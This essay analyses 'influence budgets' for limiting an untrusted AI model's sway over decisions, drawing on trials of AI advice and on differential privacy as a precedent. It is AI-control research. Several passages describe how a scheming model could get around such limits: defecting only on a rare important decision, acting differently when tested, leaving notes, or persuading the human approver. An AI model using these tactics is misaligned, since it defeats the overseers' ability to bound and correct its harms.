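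If both sources lead to the same belief, this measure gives each a share of one half. That is more sensible than giving the person zero, but it doesn't show whether removing the machine would have changed anything. The measure also describes how an ideal person would combine the evidence, but investigators usually know only what the real person did.

### Showing and hiding the advice

A randomised trial avoids these problems by comparing decisions made with the advice and without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must pay cash bail or can go free on a signature. A simple scoring system recommended one or the other in every case. The researchers chose at random whether the judge would see the recommendation.

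Showing the recommendations to the judge raised agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from 69.9% when they were hidden to 75.5% when they were shown. The 75.5% figure alone could overstate their influence, because the judge often made the same decision without seeing them.

Applying Douer and Meyer's formula to the trial's counts gives the judge a share of 83% when the recommendation was visible and 91% when it was hidden. The formula therefore assigns the scoring system a 9% share even when its recommendation was hidden and could not have affected the decisions. The fall from 91% to 83% is better evidence of influence than either figure alone.

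When the system recommended cash bail, showing the judge this recommendation raised the rate of cash bail from 43% to 52%, and when it recommended release, the rate fell from 15% to 11%. Together, these changes imply that the recommendations changed at least about 5% of decisions, subject to sampling error. The overall rate would have hidden this effect because the changes nearly cancel out. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendations and 25.6% with them.

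Finding out whether the decisions improved is harder. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the arrested person would have behaved if released on a signature, so neither group's error rate is known. The researchers could still estimate the difference between the two rates. The unknown part of each rate is the share of people who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature, and random assignment makes this share the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. They found that showing the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, and that following them in every case would generally have led to more errors.

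Results seem to be similar in other courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override it. Most of the tools that give this advice use simple statistical formulas, so the results may not apply to a language model that can give arguments for its recommendations.

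*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians in the same network of Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language-model assistant, in a trial that included 9,691 patients. The trial randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who saw the advice for one patient might apply it to the next, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the assistant's influence. The bail trial randomised by case, so it could have this problem.

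The assistant clearly changed what clinicians wrote. Expert reviewers looked at 2,000 consultations and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the assistant, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the assistant, but not significantly so. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more.

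The assistant therefore had a substantial influence on the clinical record, but any effect on patients' health over the next two weeks was too small to detect. Many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician writes. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

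Counting how often clinicians followed the advice would have given a different impression. In 1,000 cases where the assistant raised a serious alert, the clinicians followed its advice fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. Experts rated 92% of this advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but thought the clinicians' responses were justified in only 28% of cases. This suggests that the clinicians, like the students, often gave too little weight to good advice.

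### Deliberately wrong advice

These trials all used advice that was meant to help, so they measure exercised influence. Available influence depends on how people respond to deliberately bad advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

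| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. This compares bad suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing useful help. Still, a model that behaved well until people trusted it could apparently greatly influence individual readings.

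AI training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

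These experiments give only a lower bound on how much a model could influence a person's decisions. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and a capable model might find more convincing errors or save them for cases where the person was least sure.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

A model might also influence people gradually, through many small nudges. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups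 used an unmodified chatbot during that time, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth as large as the open one and barely distinguishable from zero.

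One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among people whom the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

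Weekly surveys found no detectable change at any point and no clear upward trend. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Estimating influence by counting contacts can greatly overestimate it. People in the covert group had an average of 1.8 to 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, depending on which side the chatbot took. Multiplying these averages by the 21-point shift from one open conversation would predict a shift of 38 to 63 points, but the actual shift was about 1 point. A passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument, and repeating it may add little.

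Small effects on individual voters can add up to change an election because every vote counts toward the result. Suppose 49.6% of a million voters support a proposal. If a chatbot raises support by one percentage point, the proposal gains 10,000 votes and the result changes, even though few voters' decisions depended on the chatbot. Velez and colleagues also note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

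A determined company could probably influence people more than the chatbot in this experiment did. The researchers told the chatbot to be subtle and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But stronger persuasion would be easier to notice. Even with the chatbot told to be subtle, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

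### Legal thresholds

Some laws also depend on how much a machine influences a person's decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to comply by having an employee approve each result. Douer and Meyer object that such an employee's real contribution will probably be minimal.

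The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated credit scores, which banks used to decide whether to lend. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

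The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar test. It treats AI systems as high-risk when they are used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness. But it exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Examples include a system that performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

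Neither test gives a numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether advice that changed one decision in twenty, as in the bail trial, would count as material. Frequent agreement with a score also doesn't show that the score influenced the decisions. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score would have a small human share under Douer and Meyer's measure, but its staff might have refused the same applicants based on their files alone. To find out, the bank would have to hide the score from its staff in some cases and compare the decisions.

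## Whether an influence budget is a useful measure of safety

The case for an influence budget rests on four premises:

1. Overseers can measure influence well enough to enforce a limit.
2. A limit on influence also limits harm.
3. The measure keeps working once someone benefits from a low reading.
4. A system that stays within the limit is still useful.

Each of the four premises holds for only some measures and arrangements. An influence budget helps with safety only if all four hold for the same measure in the same arrangement.

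### Measuring influence well enough

Any measurement of influence depends on the baseline. A company could compare its new untrusted model with last year's untrusted model and report almost no influence because the two behave almost identically, although both might be dangerous. Overseers can prevent this by choosing the baseline in advance, usually the trusted model. This works less well when no trusted model can do the task. The baseline is then to leave the task undone, so the maximum ratio becomes infinite as soon as the untrusted model completes it.

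Rare harms are harder to rule out. If overseers see no harm in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs with no harm.

Detailed outcomes are also hard to compare. Suppose overseers collect 100 essays from each of two identical models. All 200 essays will probably be different, so a simple comparison of the two samples gives a total variation distance of 1, although the true distance is 0. Sorting the essays into a few categories first gives a more sensible estimate, but it misses any influence on essays that stays within a category.

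However, overseers don't have to measure a limit they have built into the system. For example, if the untrusted model can only choose among three answers drawn from the trusted model, overseers know without any test runs that the maximum ratio is no more than 3. The first premise is therefore much easier to defend for limits on available influence than for estimates of exercised influence.

### From limits on influence to limits on harm

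The second premise fails when influence is measured in bits, because one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent payment. Bounding the total variation distance limits how much the probability of harm can rise, but the limit is too loose for rare disasters. Bounding the maximum ratio keeps the probability of harm within a fixed multiple of its baseline value. That is enough only if the baseline is safe, and a baseline that imitates trusted people may be unsafe.

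Overseers could improve the weaker measures by weighting influence according to what is at stake. Give each outcome y a cost s(y) of zero or more, and count only the outcomes that become likelier:

weighted influence = Σ s(y) × max(P(y) − Q(y), 0)

P is the distribution over outcomes with the untrusted model, and Q is the baseline distribution. The expected cost can't rise by more than the weighted influence, because the formula leaves out only the outcomes that become less likely, and those changes lower the expected cost.

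In the four-answer example, suppose the harmful answer D has a cost of 1,000, B and C have a cost of 1 each, and A has a cost of 0. The table compares the original untrusted model with its two variations.

| Untrusted model | Total variation distance | Weighted influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Moves from A to B, adding no harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes harm 50 times as likely and changes little else | 0.049 | 49 |

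The second model has ten times as much influence as the third when measured by total variation distance, but about a hundredth as much after weighting.

Overseers who know how much harm every outcome would cause could calculate the expected harm directly and wouldn't need a budget, but a budget can give a coarser bound when they know less. Suppose they know only Mᵢ, the most harm that decision i could cause, and limit the distance at that decision to dᵢ. If earlier decisions don't change the circumstances of later ones, the expected harm rises by at most Σ Mᵢdᵢ.

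For example, an untrusted model might write 1,000 greetings that could each do at most $1 of damage, and decide on one payment that could lose $100,000. A weighted budget of $1,000 would let the model write every greeting freely or have an influence of 0.01 over the payment, but not both. An unweighted budget would count full control of one greeting the same as full control of the payment.

Overseers can also set a separate budget for each class of outcome. For example, they could set a limit of zero for deleted records and a high limit for messages to customers. Sorting outcomes into classes is easier than judging them, because software can recognise a payment to a new payee without determining whether the company owes the money.

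These separate limits add up, though. If the model may raise the probability of each of 20 mutually exclusive harms by 0.1 percentage points, it may raise the overall probability of harm by 2 percentage points. A message that persuades an employee to delete records could also bypass the limit on deletions if the software counted it only as a message.

### When the measure becomes a target

A measure of influence can stop being informative once someone has a reason to keep it low. An untrusted model could behave like the trusted model in almost every decision and differently in one that matters. If it departs from the trusted model in only one of 1,000 decisions, its average distance is at most 0.001, and overseers who examine 50 decisions at random have a 5% chance of examining the important one. Even if they do examine it, they might be too late to prevent the damage.

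Testing the model beforehand may not help if it behaves differently during tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

Companies can also game an influence measure, for instance by defining outcomes so coarsely that the measure misses most of the model's influence. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set limits on AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a similar concern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replying that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

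A limit on available influence is less vulnerable to a scheming model because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A model that chooses among three trusted answers gains nothing by recognising a test, and it can't save up influence for an important decision because the maximum ratio there is still 3.

This protection covers only the influence the overseers have accounted for. If the model can leave notes for later decisions or talk to the person who approves its choices, it has influence that the limit doesn't cover. Ratios also multiply over decisions, so a limit of 3 on each of ten decisions allows a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

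### What a limit costs in usefulness

The fourth premise is that a limited system can still do valuable work. Suppose people give each outcome a score f(y) between a and b. The untrusted model's gain over the baseline is the difference in expected score:

gain = Σ f(y) [P(y) − Q(y)] = Σ [f(y) − a] [P(y) − Q(y)]

Subtracting a changes nothing because the differences P(y) − Q(y) add up to zero. In the second sum, outcomes that become less likely contribute zero or less. For the others, f(y) − a is at most b − a, and their differences in probability add up to the total variation distance. Therefore

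gain ≤ (b − a) × TV(P, Q)

On a 100-point scale, a distance of 0.1 allows a gain of at most 10 points. To gain that much, the model would have to replace the worst possible outcome with the best in 10% of cases.

The actual gain is usually smaller. Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D score 60, 100, 50 and 0. The trusted model averages 67 points and the untrusted model 79.5. If random deferral leaves 20% of decisions to the untrusted model, the distance falls to 0.1, but the gain is only 2.5 points.

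A strict limit on total variation distance can make the untrusted model almost useless. Suppose overseers want the model to add at most one percentage point to the chance of a disaster over 1,000 decisions, and they divide this allowance equally among the decisions. The limit for each decision is then 0.00001, so the model can improve the average score by at most a thousandth of a point.

Limiting the maximum ratio gives a much better tradeoff. A limit of R allows a total variation distance of up to 1 − 1/R, so a limit of 3 allows a gain of up to 67 percentage points while preventing any harm from becoming more than three times as likely.

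Suppose the untrusted model chooses among three trusted answers and prefers B, then A, then C. The average score is 79.5 points, the same as when the untrusted model answers alone. The untrusted model alone answers D 5% of the time, but here D takes effect only when all three trusted answers are D, which happens once in a billion decisions. If the model turned hostile and chose D whenever it could, the probability of harm would be only 0.3%. This arrangement therefore satisfies all four premises for this single decision.

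The example is favourable because the trusted model already gives the best answer 20% of the time. A limit loose enough to make a one-in-a-million answer common would also let an equally rare disaster become common, unless overseers could tell the two apart. Influence budgets are therefore most promising when a trusted model can produce good answers but isn't good at recognising them.

### Privacy budgets

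The closest working precedent is differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. Organisations usually meet it by adding random noise to their figures. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, call two databases neighbours if they differ in at most one entry. A procedure M satisfies the standard if, for every pair of neighbouring databases x and x′ and every set S of possible results,

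P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

For a privacy budget, one person's data is the contribution and the published result is the outcome. The budget sets a limit on ε and a small allowance δ for cases in which the ratio is higher than e^ε. If δ is zero, the ratio is at most e^ε. The budget limits available influence because it must hold whatever the person's data might be.

Suppose an agency publishes the number of left-handed people in a town. Changing one person's answer changes the true count by at most 1. The agency adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero. One person's answer can therefore change the probability of any published result by at most that factor. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so changing one answer can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

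Further analysis of the published figure can't weaken this guarantee. Similarly, a limit on the maximum ratio of an untrusted model's contributions still holds after later editing, as long as the editor doesn't consult the untrusted model again.

If the agency answers several questions, the simplest way to track the total privacy loss is to add up the values of ε. Ten counts with ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most 1. But analysts often choose their next question, and how accurate an answer they need, after seeing earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues point out that earlier theorems allowed the questions to adapt but required the number of questions and the ε for each to be fixed in advance. To remove this restriction, they define a privacy filter, which stops the analysis before it exceeds a preset budget, and a privacy odometer, which keeps a running upper limit on the privacy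 loss so far.

Simple addition works for both tools. There is also a less pessimistic way to calculate the total, because many small privacy losses partly cancel out. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give a filter that uses it even when each cost depends on earlier answers. If every step has a δ of zero, the analysis stays within its budget of ε and δ as long as

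√(2 ln(1/δ) Σ εᵢ²) + ½ Σ εᵢ² ≤ ε

For 1,000 steps that each use 0.01 of the budget, with an overall δ of one in a million, the left side is about 1.7, compared with 10 by simple addition. The filter requires a target fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer based on this kind of calculation must sometimes give a slightly higher total. Intuitively, someone free to stop at any time can wait for an unusually revealing run of answers.

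An influence budget could use the same calculation, but only if it limited both decreases and increases in an outcome's probability. Differential privacy limits both, because its rule must still hold when the two databases are swapped. In the earlier example, a one-sided limit of 0.01 nats per decision let the 1,000-step plan's probability rise from one in a million to 2.2%, because the model could make unfavourable decisions about 72% rarer. A two-sided limit would keep the plan's probability below about 7 in a million.

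The two-sided limit would also prevent the untrusted model from correcting most of the trusted model's mistakes. If the trusted model made a particular error 10% of the time, an untrusted model with a limit of 0.01 nats would have to make the same error at least 9.9% of the time.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the detailed results of the 2020 census. In the previous three censuses, it had protected people's answers mainly by swapping some household records between areas. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), after the 2010 census the Bureau simulated an attack on its results by reconstructing individual records from the published tables and matching them with commercial data. It estimated that this could reveal the race or ethnicity of 17% of the population with high certainty, although an outsider couldn't have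 checked the matches against the confidential census records.

The mathematics doesn't determine how large ε should be. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) describes a spectrum from perfect privacy and low accuracy when ε is zero to perfect accuracy and low privacy when ε is infinite. To choose a value, the Bureau applied the method to its 2010 data, published the results and asked users for comments. Many users wanted more accurate figures for small places, tribal areas and racial and ethnic groups, so the Bureau repeatedly increased the budget.

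| Date | Data | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | People, trial version | 4 | 55 |
| April 2021 | People, trial version | 10.3 | 30,000 |
| June 2021 | People, final data for drawing voting districts | 17.14 | 28 million |
| May 2023 | People and housing, including more detailed tables | 53 | 10²³ |

The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports that the Bureau chose its April 2021 privacy-loss budget after more than 600 experimental runs. In June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced a total budget of 19.61 for the districting data, including 2.47 for housing. One accuracy target was for the largest demographic group's share to be within five percentage points of the collected figure 95% of the time in areas of more than 500 people. This suggests that the need for accuracy influenced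 the budget at least as much as any estimate of tolerable risk.

An ε of 17.14 is a very weak guarantee by itself. Suppose an attacker initially thinks a person is equally likely to have given either of two answers. Ignoring δ, this budget allows the attacker to become more than 99.99999% certain which one the person gave. This is an upper bound, and real attacks may reveal far less.

Critics objected to the decision for opposite reasons. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy for districting, arguing that it would make the numbers inaccurate. The demographer Steven Ruggles objected that the budget was too high to protect privacy. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said in a 2021 story carried by News Center Maine.

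The National Academies panel found that the Bureau had never set a total budget for all its 2020 census products, although the theory calls for one. It also noted that the final values were at levels "previously believed to be disclosive", and that users had no understandable measure of how much the increases had raised the risk.

*The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (2024) proves that the noise the Census Bureau added gave stronger privacy than the Bureau had established, so the Bureau could have added less and still met its stated guarantee. Overseers who add up worst cases for an untrusted model could similarly overestimate its influence and lose useful work for no gain in safety.

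In June 2026, the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, banned the method for new products. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the Bureau to publish less detailed figures instead or, as a last resort, to withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust, and that the order doesn't affect 2020 results that are already public. But John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find the less detailed data unusable, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

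The census shows that people can agree on how to define a budget and still disagree about how large it should be. A company with an influence budget would face similar pressure to raise the budget whenever it blocked profitable work. Without an estimate of the added risk, the company's overseers might struggle to justify refusing.

### Where the analogy breaks

The Census Bureau adds the noise itself, so it knows the probabilities and can prove that its procedure meets the standard. Overseers don't know the probabilities of an untrusted model's contributions, and the model's past behaviour may not reveal them. Overseers can give a comparable proof only if the arrangement itself limits the model's influence, for example by having the model choose among trusted answers.

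Differential privacy also avoids most disputes about which baseline to use, because it compares databases that differ in one entry. An influence budget requires someone to choose a trusted model as its baseline, and the guarantee is only as good as that choice.

The most important difference is that limiting a model's influence can sacrifice more usefulness than limiting a person's influence on a statistic. A statistical agency doesn't need to reveal anything about a particular person, and noise matters less as groups get larger. With ε = 0.1, Laplace noise changes a count by 10 on average, which is an error of 0.01% in a count of 100,000 but 20% in a count of 50. An untrusted model is often the only source of the extra ability a company wants, so the company loses some of that ability when it limits the model's influence. The company also can't add noise to its decisions as freely as an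 agency adds noise to a table, because approving payments at random would itself be harmful.

Influence budgets are at a much earlier stage than privacy budgets, which themselves lack fully settled standards. When NIST, the US standards agency, finalised its guidelines for evaluating privacy guarantees in 2025, it described differential privacy as relatively mature but said a lack of standards could make it difficult to use effectively.

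### Comparing a budget with a direct estimate of harm

The Census Bureau's simulated attack estimated harm directly. Its result, a 17% share of confirmed matches, is easier to understand than an ε of 17.14, but it depends on the attacker's methods and data. The share rose to 58% when the Bureau assumed that outside data would improve and replaced the commercial data with its own confidential records. The privacy budget requires no such assumption, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to identify a resident.

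Overseers can estimate an untrusted model's harm directly by running the whole system on realistic tasks, counting the harmful outcomes and weighting them by severity. This method needs no baseline and includes the effects of editors and human decisions. It also distinguishes a model that writes unusual greetings from one that makes fraudulent payments, even if both have the same influence. But it works only if overseers can recognise harm and the model behaves the same way in testing as in real use.

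Combining the two methods can avoid the second requirement. If overseers run a trusted model 3,000 times and see no harm, they can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below 0.1%. If an untrusted model then chooses among three of the trusted model's answers, the harm rate per decision is at most about 0.3%, however the untrusted model behaves. The overseers get this limit by testing only the trusted model.

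Overseers could instead let the untrusted model answer alone in 3,000 tests. If they again saw no harm, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.1%, but only if the model behaved the same way in real use. Let p be the probability that the model passed the tests but would always cause harm afterwards. The overall risk could then be about 0.1% + p. If p is above 0.2%, the choice among trusted answers has the smaller upper limit. Few overseers could justify a p below 0.2% for a model they call untrusted.

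Direct estimates are still useful after overseers set the limit, because they can show that one of its assumptions is wrong. If a limit of 0.3% per decision holds, 1,000 decisions should lead to no more than three harmful outcomes on average, and the chance of ten or more is at most about 0.1%. Ten harmful outcomes would be strong evidence that the trusted model is less safe than it appeared in tests, or that the untrusted model has influence that the limit doesn't cover.
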